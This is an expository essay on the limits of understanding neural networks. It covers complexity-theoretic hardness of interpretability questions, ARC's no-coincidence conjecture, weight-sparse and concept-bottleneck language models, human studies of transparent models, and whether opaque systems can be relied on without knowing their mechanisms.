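For a coNP question, a "no" answer has evidence we could check quickly. For example, one accepted paper with eleven pages and tiny print would show that those features do not guarantee rejection. Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma two p") contains questions about whether some choice works in every case. Even if someone told us the right k inputs, we would still have to check that no way of filling in the other inputs changed the output. #P contains problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem rather than finding one. Computer scientists believe that the complete problems in Σ₂ᵖ are harder than those in NP, and that those in #P are harder still.

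These results partly support the common belief that trees and linear models are more transparent than networks. Every question in the table is at least as hard to answer for the multilayer network as for the other models. But neither simpler model is more transparent than the other overall. The smallest guarantee is easier to find for a single unit than for a tree, while counting is easier for the tree. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison depends on the questions they chose.

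They also found that, under a further assumption, the question about changing k inputs is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided the weights do not have too many digits.

### A network that we understand and still cannot answer questions about

To show that the question about k changes is NP-complete, Barceló and colleagues translated a known problem, vertex cover, into it. Vertex cover is the problem of deciding whether k guards can stand at the junctions of a museum's corridors so that every corridor has a guard at at least one end.

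A small network can represent the museum. It has one input for each junction, which is 1 if a guard stands there, and one relu unit for each corridor. For a corridor between junctions u and v, the unit computes

relu(1 − x_u − x_v)

which is 1 if both ends are empty and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 when all these units are off. With no guards the output is 0, and asking whether we can reverse it by changing at most k inputs is the same as asking whether k guards are enough.

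We know exactly how this network works, because each unit detects whether one particular corridor is unguarded. We can predict its output for any arrangement of guards. But if P ≠ NP, we cannot efficiently answer a question about all the arrangements at once for every museum. Appel and Haken were in a similar position with the four colour theorem before their program finished. So a question about a network can be hard even for someone who knows its mechanism, and the results of Barceló and colleagues do not show that any network's mechanism is hidden.

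### Finding circuits

Interpretability researchers more often ask which parts of a network perform a particular task. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it is to find those parts. The museum example shows why one version of this search is hard.

Suppose a network outputs 1 whenever at least one of its 100 hidden units is on, and each input on our list of tests turns on exactly two of them. We want the smallest circuit, meaning the fewest hidden units we can keep while the network still outputs 1 on every test. We can draw this as a graph in which each unit is a vertex and each test is an edge joining the two units it turns on. The smallest circuit is then the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge. Finding that set is the vertex cover problem, so an efficient method that always found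 the smallest circuit would also solve vertex cover efficiently.

Checking a proposed circuit on a fixed list of tests is quick, since we only have to run it, but checking it on every possible input can be much harder. Relu units can compute the basic operations of logic. For inputs of 0 or 1, relu(1 − x) is "not" and relu(x + y − 1) is "and". A network could therefore contain a unit that turns on only when its input solves a large logic puzzle. Deleting that unit would make a difference only if the puzzle had a solution, so finding out whether the unit ever matters can be as hard as finding out whether the puzzle has a solution.

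Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by settling for a circuit that works on the tests but may not be the smallest. They can delete components one at a time, keeping each deletion that doesn't make the circuit fail, until removing any remaining component would make it fail. With 100 components, this takes at most 5,050 checks.

For the museum, an easy method never uses more than twice the minimum number of guards. We pick any unguarded corridor, put guards at both ends, and repeat until every corridor has a guard. The corridors we picked share no junctions, so any solution needs at least one different guard for each of them, where we used two.

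Approximation has limits too. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that many optimisation problems are therefore NP-hard even if we want an answer only slightly better than a standard method gives. Khot and Regev had already shown that, if the conjecture is true, no efficient method for vertex cover can guarantee a cover noticeably smaller than twice the minimum, unless P = NP. Barceló and colleagues found that, for their counting question, an efficient method can get as close as we like to the right count for a single unit, but under standard assumptions no such method exists for multilayer networks.

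### What the proofs assume

Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* lists the question as unsolved as of 23 November 2026, despite AI systems' success with other famous problems that year. If P equaled NP, efficient methods would exist for every yes-or-no question in the table, including the Σ₂ᵖ one. Those methods might still be too slow to use, since a method that takes n^100 steps counts as efficient.

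That same week, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of a related statement, VP ≠ VNP. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. Calculating it for large tables is #P-complete, like the counting question about networks. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a polynomial number of steps. Ordinary programs can also use other operations, so they might still be able to answer the counting question efficiently.

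Fortnow concluded that settling P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine". The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far" (Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). Given the past year's events in mathematics, neither forecast deserves much confidence.

Assumptions about hardness can also fail. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, implies that solving a standard kind of logic puzzle with n variables takes a number of steps exponential in n. Aaronson (2026) reported that an OpenAI model refuted it in October with a method that takes roughly e^(n/√log n) steps. For a million variables, this reduces the exponent from a million to about 270,000, ignoring constants. The puzzles are still infeasible to solve in the worst case. Barceló and colleagues' comparison of trees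 with networks does not rely on the hypothesis.

### Every method fails somewhere

The more serious limitation is that these results are about worst cases. They show that no efficient method works for every network in a class that includes networks deliberately designed to contain puzzles. Companies regularly solve NP-complete problems with huge numbers of variables, because practical problems often have a structure that a program can exploit. Nanda and colleagues explained the network that added numbers modulo 113 by noticing the rotations, without searching the roughly 10^154 subsets of its 512 hidden units.

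No result of this kind could show that one particular network is hard to understand. For any given network, the smallest circuit is a definite list of components, and a program that prints this list takes almost no time. That program exists even if nobody knows which one it is, so the question about that one network has a fast method. The problem can be hard only when a single method has to work for an unlimited number of networks.

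The hardness results support the claim that every efficient method fails on some network. They don't support the stronger claim that there is a single network on which every efficient method fails, because each method may fail on a different one.

The results therefore describe how hard a given question is for a class of observers studying a class of systems. This is the relational view, extended from one network and one person to whole classes. The difficulty depends partly on the network, since the question about k changes is easy for a single relu unit and hard for several layers of them. It also depends on the observer, since the demon could try every combination.

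This partly supports Alvarado's position. If P ≠ NP, there are questions for which no improvement to the observer will produce an efficient method that works for every network. This applies to a person, a company or an AI system, as long as its resources grow only polynomially. But it doesn't follow that any network people actually use is among the hard cases.

Someone might also make a network hard to understand on purpose. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says most cryptographers believe it is possible to disguise any program so that no efficient observer could learn more from it than its input-output behaviour.

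### Networks with no short description

A different kind of limit is on how short an explanation can be. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A file of a million zeros can be printed by a very short program, but most files cannot. There are 2^n possible files of n bits, and fewer than 2^(n−20) programs that are more than 20 bits shorter. So fewer than one file in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

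This argument depends on no unproved assumption, and it applies even to Laplace's demon. If a network's weights are incompressible in this sense, no observer can find a description of them much shorter than the weights themselves.

But trained weights are not typical files. The Alignment Research Center discusses AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules and the training algorithm, plus the random numbers used in training, could reproduce all its weights. This description is useless to someone who wants to know how AlphaZero chooses a move. A similar description of a language model would be far longer than the model's weights, because it would have to include the training text.

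A network with incompressible weights can still be easy to understand. If the million idle units we imagined adding to network B had random input weights, nobody could shorten the list of weights by much, but B would be no harder to understand.

Sophistication is a better measure for this purpose. Roughly, it is the length of the program we need to describe the structured part of a file, leaving out whatever looks random. A random file has high Kolmogorov complexity but low sophistication, because it has almost no structure to describe. A network that had memorised a million coin tosses would be similar. We could explain in a sentence that it looks up the answers, even though the list of tosses would be long.

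The troubling case is a network with an enormous amount of structure that has no shorter description. That would be a fact about the network, regardless of the observer. The demon could still know the whole structure, but people would be ignorant of how the network works because they need short explanations.

Nobody could prove that a large network has no short description if every kind of program counts as a description. Suppose we could prove, for some list of weights, that every program that prints the list has at least a billion bits. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one of this kind and print the weights that the proof was about, which would contradict the proof. Proofs are possible for narrower kinds of description. For instance, it can be possible to prove that no network with fewer than 400 weights gives the same outputs as the original.

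### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center, which published the 432-weight network, hopes that striking behaviour always has a reason. It takes the idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they could not find a proof. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits, here meaning networks of logic gates.

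The circuits are reversible, which means that none of their gates ever gives the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit C turns 3n bits into 3n bits. Let us call C zero-avoiding if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every zero-avoiding C, some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
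- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

A zero-avoiding circuit would be an outrageous coincidence if outputs were random. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would therefore expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about e^(−1024), or 10^(−445).

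Some circuits are zero-avoiding for an obvious reason. If C flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros always gives an output that ends in ones, and this could be described in the advice. According to the conjecture, every zero-avoiding circuit has some structure that can be described in advice, while most random circuits have none.

The advice does not have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. We still expect 2^n cases, but they come in batches of 2^n, because changing the first n bits never affects whether the output ends in zeros. We therefore expect only one batch, and the chance of none rises to about 37%. Advice that points out the untouched bits makes the absence of cases unsurprising but does not prove it, so V sometimes accepts circuits that are not zero-avoiding. A version of V that never accepted such circuits would exist only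 if NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

The conjecture is compatible with incompressibility because the advice can be much longer than the circuit, although ARC suspects that it needs to be only slightly longer. The conjecture also gives no method for finding the advice and doesn't require that a person could understand it. ARC says it isn't looking for explanations that humans can understand, and it hopes to use the ones it finds in automatic safety checks. An engineer could therefore have an explanation that a computer had checked and still not know how the network worked.

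ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023, and it remains open. ARC expects that, if true, it probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit avoids zeros by chance. The evidence for it is mostly that apparent coincidences in mathematics have tended to have reasons. Extending this work to trained networks is still far off. In June 2026, the ARC researcher who wrote the *Mike's-Eye View* admitted that the group did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into useful advice.

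ARC had made a related conjecture that estimates from a program's internal workings can always do strictly better than estimates from running it on random inputs. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an OpenAI model found a counterexample to one form of this conjecture, which makes the main version very likely false. They consider this only slight evidence against their more basic conjectures, including the weaker one that such estimates can at least match random testing.

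Refuting the no-coincidence conjecture would matter more, because it would show that any efficient standard for checking reasons either misses some zero-avoiding circuits or accepts too many random ones. ARC says it might then lose faith that neural networks can be explained in its sense.

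## Whether building networks differently removes the ignorance

The engineers who spent one week with network A and another with a language model were comparing a toy network with a system that does far more. In a fairer test of the system view, the same observers would study two networks that do the same job about equally well, one of them built to be easy to read. If they understood that one better, the difference could not be due to their own abilities or the difficulty of the job. Since late 2025, several groups have built networks that make this test possible.

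### A network with most of its connections removed

In an ordinary language model, each unit has connections to thousands of others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at OpenAI to predict Python code, in which each unit has only a few connections. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each layer's tables and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A unit with so few connections is less able to take part in many unrelated computations.

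To test whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched automatically for the smallest circuit that could still do it, penalizing each part they kept and freezing the rest at their average activity. They ran the same search on an ordinary "dense" model that predicted code about equally well. For any given level of performance on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Deleting a circuit from the complete model badly damaged its performance, so the model depended on those parts.

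One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, since Python accepts 'hello' or "hello" but not a mixture. The circuit for this has 12 parts and nine connections, and it works as follows:

1. When the model reads the opening mark, two units in the first layer respond. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, a later attention layer looks back for the place where the first unit was active.
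3. It copies the second unit's value from that place to the end of the text.
4. If the value is positive, the model predicts a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict the model's mistakes. This circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. This is an unreliable way to count, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 in a text of 10 tokens but only 0.02 in a text of 100. They therefore predicted that the model would fail on very long nested lists, and it did. They could also make it close a simple list with two brackets by putting stray opening brackets in a comment above the list.

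Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, then worked through them by hand, which took about a day each. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI's summary for general readers, acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

### Whether the circuits were really there

A small circuit is good evidence that we understand a model only if the model works that way. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. It then tried a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a phrase about a man with "is" and a phrase about a woman with "when". Training on the stories would not reward such a rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that got more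 than 95% of cases right. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 parts.

In another task, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The two people always had opposite genders in the examples used for the search, so a circuit could succeed by outputting the pronoun that didn't match Mia's gender. The search often found circuits that did this and were nearly always wrong when both people had the same gender. The complete model got 81% of those same-gender sentences right, so it must have used a different method.

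The post attributes these failures to the search rather than to sparse training. Its experiments may also have made the problem worse by setting discarded parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activity. The bracket circuit has better support than the others because the long lists also caused errors in the complete model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined weights one at a time, using the same language model as the observer for every network. They set a single weight to zero, collected the passages where this most changed the network's predictions, and had the language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. The rule passed if switching the weight back on only where the rule applied restored at least 75% of the lost performance, and switching it on everywhere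 else restored no more than 25%. One weight in a sparse model, for instance, mattered around words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

In the strictest version of this test, a rule had to hold up across ten samples of text that the language model had not seen. The most direct comparison was between two networks with the same architecture and the same training stories. Of the nonzero weights that the researchers sampled, 9.6% passed in the sparse network and 1.5% in the dense one. The language model was therefore about six times as likely to explain a weight in the sparse network, but it still failed with about nine in ten. The pass rate was 15% for one of OpenAI's sparse models and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text. Even a rule that passes shows only when a weight matters, which is less than knowing what the weight does.

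### What a gain for the same observer proves

This is good evidence for the modest system view, because the main difference between the two story models was how many connections they had. It also refines Søgaard's claim that size makes models opaque. Gao and colleagues found that making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made it more capable and easier to interpret. Opacity seems to depend on how many other parts each part relies on, not on how many parts there are.

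But the gain does not prove that the dense networks were unknowable, just as print being easier to read does not make handwriting illegible. The researchers discovered the trick with long lists by studying a sparse model, but it also fooled dense models of similar ability, so they had learned something about the dense models too. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a dense model's circuits can be described as economically with the model's own units as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

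Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) built a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 units in each layer's main block can be active at once. A second language model described what a unit responded to, then used that description to predict whether the unit would be active in new passages. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for units in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. The researchers then trained a dense block to imitate a sparse one, and each unit in the dense copy was a mixture of about 150 units from the original.

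Someone who had only the dense copy would find units that each responded to many unrelated things. Korznikov and colleagues could say which things were mixed together because they also had the original. The copy was therefore hard to interpret but still knowable, and the difficulty depended on what else the reader had.

### What legibility costs

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that models for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to grant bail, can often be understandable without losing accuracy, although many people have assumed otherwise. When the data are a table of meaningful facts, like a person's age and number of previous offences, a short list of rules may predict about as well as a complicated model. Rudin concluded that organisations should then use the model people can follow, instead of attaching explanations to one they cannot. *Manipulating and Measuring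 Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) also cites several studies in which simple models were as accurate as complex ones.

Text is not a table of meaningful facts, and nobody has a short list of rules for writing Python. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits that do this can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Sparse models have a few nonzero weights scattered among zeros, so they make poor use of the fast circuits. Some of the opacity of today's networks may therefore come from what current chips compute efficiently rather than from what intelligence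 requires.

Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models to ever match the most capable dense ones. They had trouble keeping their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still describes this as a challenge.

Other designs have smaller drawbacks but make less of the network readable. In early 2026, the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) concluded that models built to be interpretable typically did worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. Another, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), noted that researchers had tested most such designs only at small or moderate scale. Two larger attempts at such designs followed that summer.

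In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) leave the weights dense but restrict what passes between them. Before each layer's main block of units, the model has to express its activity using a few features from a very large fixed set. The block receives only those features, so they are the ones it uses, whereas the features a sparse autoencoder finds may not be the ones a model uses. A version with 1.3 billion weights cost 8 to 14 times as much to train as an ordinary model of similar ability.

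The largest of these models is Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which has eight billion weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model passes its activity through a layer of concepts just before choosing a word. More than 33,000 of these concepts have plain English labels, which the model learned from annotated text. The score for each possible word is the sum of contributions from the concepts, plus a remainder. The score for "goal" might consist of three points from a concept for football, one from a concept for news reports, and half a point from the remainder.

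Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six ordinary models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. In experiments with smaller models, the loss in performance from adding the concept layer did not grow with scale. These results are the best evidence so far that a language model can be made partly readable with only a modest loss in performance, although the six models were also trained on different data and are much less capable than the best models.

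Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their kind of interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency". The concept layer shows which concepts favoured a word, but an ordinary transformer beneath it has already done most of the computation. If the model added 36 and 59, the layer might show that a concept for arithmetic was active without showing how the model got 95.

The model also has three times as many unlabeled concepts as labeled ones. Madsen and colleagues report that 87.6% of the final score goes through the concept layer, but this figure includes both kinds. When they removed the part that bypasses the concept layer, the model lost so much ability that they put that part back. The concepts people had named in advance were apparently not enough to maintain the model's performance.

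### Whether people do better with a transparent model

The observers so far have been specialists or other language models, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of facts about each apartment. Some had a version that used only the floor area and the number of bathrooms, and others had one that used eight facts. Some could see the weights, and others could see only the predictions. The two versions made the same prediction after rounding for nearly all the apartments, so any differences between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

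Participants in the first experiment guessed each of the model's predictions before seeing it. Those who could see the weights of the two-fact model guessed best, while those who could see all the weights of the eight-fact model guessed worst, behind even the people who saw no weights. Understanding the small model did not lead people to follow its predictions more closely, though they would have made better estimates if they had.

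The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. Most surprisingly, people who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who saw no weights, even though they had the information they needed to catch the error. A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers were distracting people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model than people who didn't, but with it there was no significant difference. This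 fits the researchers' explanation, although people may also have stuck too closely to their earlier guesses in the first two experiments.

These results are compatible with the system view, because a model with two visible weights was easier to predict than one with eight. They fit the relational view particularly well, because seeing the weights made it easier to tell what the model would predict but harder to tell whether it was wrong about a particular apartment.

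Whether readable weights helped also depended on who was reading them. The researchers saw the model's weakness when they read how heavily it weighted bathrooms, and they invented the three-bathroom apartment from that. The same weights obscured the weakness for participants, who were working through a series of apartments for a few dollars. These experiments tested only laypeople with one type of very simple model, so they don't show how specialists would do with a readable language model.

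### Whether a readable copy explains the original

Since readable networks take more compute, a company might prefer to keep its opaque network and train a readable one to imitate it. Rudin objected to this kind of explanation, arguing that a copy that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%, and that nobody would need the original if the copy always agreed. The second point is weaker for weight-sparse models, because a company would still have a reason to use a dense original that took a hundredth of the compute to run.

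A copy can also agree with the original on every test and still explain it badly, as network B would if someone used it to explain network A. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a small logic network whose workings were already known. Cross-layer transcoders, the readable stand-ins that Anthropic's researchers used to trace circuits, could replace a chain of several steps in that network with a sum of single steps and still match its behaviour. A stand-in with this fault might link Dallas directly to Austin when the original had gone through Texas.

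Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model as a readable copy of an existing dense one, with "bridges" before every layer that translated each model's activity into the other's. The training encouraged the models to work together, so that a computation could start in one, cross a bridge and finish correctly in the other. They then found the part of the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark, changed its activity from "double" to "single" and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. In a second experiment, about whether a line of code should end with a colon, the dense model also changed in the expected direction, but less sharply.

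This is stronger evidence than matching outputs, because a change that made sense in the sparse copy had the expected effect on the dense original. It shows that the original uses a signal like the copy's, but not that it computes the signal in the same way. Gao and colleagues call the result preliminary. They suggest building such copies for one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, because copying everything a leading model does would take too much computation.

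Capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, a faithful copy of such a model would be about as hard to follow as the original, even if each of its connections was easy to read.

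## Whether a learned system can be relied on when its mechanism is unknown

If the most capable models stay hard to understand, hospitals, courts and companies will have to decide whether to use them anyway. A system is reliable if it gives acceptable results often enough under the conditions in which people use it. It can be reliable without anyone knowing how it works, just as a clock can keep good time for an owner who has never opened it. Some philosophers think good evidence of reliability is enough to justify relying on a system, whatever its mechanism.

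### The case for reliability without understanding

Humphreys's idea of essential opacity can lead to a sceptical argument. If scientists have to check every step of a computation before they may believe its result, and nobody can check every step, then nobody may believe the result. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), the philosophers Durán and Formanek reject the first premise. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, scientists may justifiably believe a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that tends to yield true results. They adapted this from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of knowledge, along with his example of an espresso machine. An unreliable machine may make one good cup by luck, but if a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, and the customer doesn't have to know how it works.

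Scientists still need evidence that the process is reliable, and Durán and Formanek describe four sources of it. The first is verification and validation. Verification shows that a program correctly carries out its mathematical model, and validation compares the results with measurements of the world. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether a result survives changes in the assumptions. The third is a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own. Scientists must also have reasons to think each source is itself reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

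They were writing about simulations, and less of this evidence is available for trained networks. A climate model's equations exist before its program does, so programmers can check the program against them. Nobody has equations that define a picture of a dog. Engineers can verify the code that multiplies a network's matrices, but the correctness of that code doesn't depend on the weights. To assess the procedure in the weights, they have only validation and the other three sources.

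The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case from medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors have also harmed people by relying on mechanisms that seemed plausible. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. *The Allure of Simplicity* describes London's reasoning as a consistency argument that people should judge learned models by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. London adds that a hospital that chooses a simpler but less accurate model may put its patients at risk.

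People have also built technologies outside medicine before understanding how they worked. The Montgolfier brothers, who built the first hot-air balloons to carry people, thought smoke lifted the balloons. They were wrong about the mechanism, but they could watch what floated and try again.

These examples show why it can be reasonable to rely on something without knowing how it works. An aspirin tablet contains the same compound as the tablets in the trials, whereas a company may replace a model with a retrained version every few weeks. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a new version may arrive before anyone has finished reviewing the old one. The Montgolfiers' mistake was harmless because their fires produced both smoke and heat, but anyone who trusted their theory would have expected cold smoke to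 lift a balloon as well.

### When a good record is not enough

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends computational reliabilism to machine learning, but denies that a high test score is enough to make a system reliable. He also looks for indicators in scientific practice and in how a scientific community assesses the work. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs. It learned to distinguish people who had criminal convictions or were wanted by the police from everyone else. Durán reports that it was right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, it was right only 48% of the time, which they took as evidence that the original network had not simply memorised the photographs.

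Durán still calls the network unreliable, because facial features alone give nobody a reason to believe that a person is a criminal. His conclusion is surely right, but it fits badly with his own definition of a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. The network apparently did that on the test photographs, though it would have trouble with others.

He also thinks that knowing the mechanism would not have helped here, since it is circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that produced it. That is a good reply to someone defending the network, but it does not apply to someone criticising it. If researchers looked inside and found that the output depended mostly on whether people were smiling, they would have an excellent reason to expect the network to clear a burglar who was smiling.

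Humphreys raised a different problem in 2020. A face-recognition system may identify a long series of suspects correctly and then make one outrageous mistake. A single mistake hardly changes the success rate, but Humphreys thought it could be serious enough for people to stop calling the system reliable. Durán (2025) replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that such errors happen when an indicator of reliability is missing, incorrect or inadequate, so the evidence for the system's reliability was weaker than it looked.

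One of Durán's examples is the European rocket Ariane 5, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996. Its guidance software tried to store a measure of horizontal speed as a 16-bit whole number, which cannot be larger than 32,767, and the value was too large. The engineers had reused the software from the earlier Ariane 4, where it had worked. Durán says a formal proof of the software's correctness would have exposed the fault. The mechanism was known, and anyone who had compared the limit with the new rocket's expected speed could have predicted the failure. A trained network may have similar limits, but nobody can look them up in its code.

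Alvarado, who had argued that some opacity does not come from the observer's limits, is more critical of the whole approach. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) raises three challenges: how justification passes from a system's supposed credentials to its results, whether an artefact's reliability can be separated from its internal features, and opacity about errors. Ariane 5 illustrates all three. Ariane 4's successful flights did not justify confidence in Ariane 5. Whether the software was safe depended on an internal feature, the size of a stored number. And nobody could tell from the record of successes where the errors would begin.

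Reliabilism can partly explain why people can rely on a system without knowing its mechanism, but it works best when they use the system in ways that have already succeeded. An espresso machine's reliability depends on its pump, but a customer can rely on the machine without knowing that it has one. Somebody who wants to use the machine on a ship or at high altitude has to decide whether its past record still applies, and the pump then becomes relevant.

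### What failure-free tests can show

Simple statistics can make the value of a good record more precise. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that one failure does not make another more or less likely. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − p)^n

If p is 0.001 and n is 3,000, (1 − p)^n is about 0.05. A system that fails more often than once in a thousand uses therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If a system does pass them all, statisticians call 0.001 the 95% upper bound on its failure rate. For other values of n, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a bound close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

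| Tests in a row without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so one mistake in 3,000 tests gives a bound of roughly 1 in 630. How long more testing takes depends mainly on how the answers are marked. If a computer can run and mark one test per second, 3 million tests take 35 days. If an expert needs ten minutes to mark each answer, the same tests take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work.

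The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 tests consist of ten slight variations on each of 300 situations, and the system treats the variations alike, they provide little more evidence than 300 tests, and the bound is closer to 0.01. Test results for one version of the system count as evidence about a new version only if engineers have some reason to think they still apply.

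The most demanding assumption is that the tests come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Suppose that 1% of real uses are of a kind that nobody tested, and that the system might fail on every one of them. After 3,000 successful tests, the upper bound is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

which is 11 times higher than before. More tests of the same kind hardly help. Even after a billion of them, the bound would not fall below 0.01.

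Sometimes nobody knows the right answer to check a learned system's output against. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes, but its data are so sparse that many very different images fit them. Astronomers would like to use machine learning because they are falling behind on the data. An image they published in 2024, for example, used data from 2018. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers should trust an opaque method to make these images only where other methods provide independent checks. Where those checks exist, they see little need for the method to be interpretable.

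Independence is hard to achieve, though. Doboszewski and Elder think existing simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, are themselves opaque. If astronomers trained ten networks on the same flawed simulation, the networks might agree because they had all learned its flaw.

### Why the mechanism matters outside the tested range

Knowing a network's mechanism can reveal a failure that its test record does not, as networks A and B illustrate. Suppose a builder uses one of them to control a staircase light with two sliding switches, and the owner wants the light off whenever both switches are in the same position. The builder tests it 3,000 times, always pushing each switch all the way up or down. Either network would pass every test. But one time in a hundred, people leave both switches halfway. B then outputs 0, as the owner wants, while A outputs 1 and turns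 the light on.

The bound of 0.011 is correct for both networks because it allows for the worst outcome in the untested cases. An engineer who knows that B measures the difference between its inputs can improve on it by ruling out any failure when the switches match. If she knows that A responds to the sum, she can predict that it will fail at the halfway position. Testing that position would also reveal the failure, but she would have to think of testing it, which is easy with two switches and much harder with a language model that accepts any text.

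In one well-known case, a neural network was better than rival models at predicting which pneumonia patients would die, but it rated patients with asthma as safer than average. In the hospital records, these patients did die less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. Testing the network on more such records would have confirmed the rating. But if a hospital had used the network to decide who needed intensive care, patients with asthma might have lost the treatment that was keeping them alive. The researchers preferred a less accurate model because they could see its weight for asthma and correct it.

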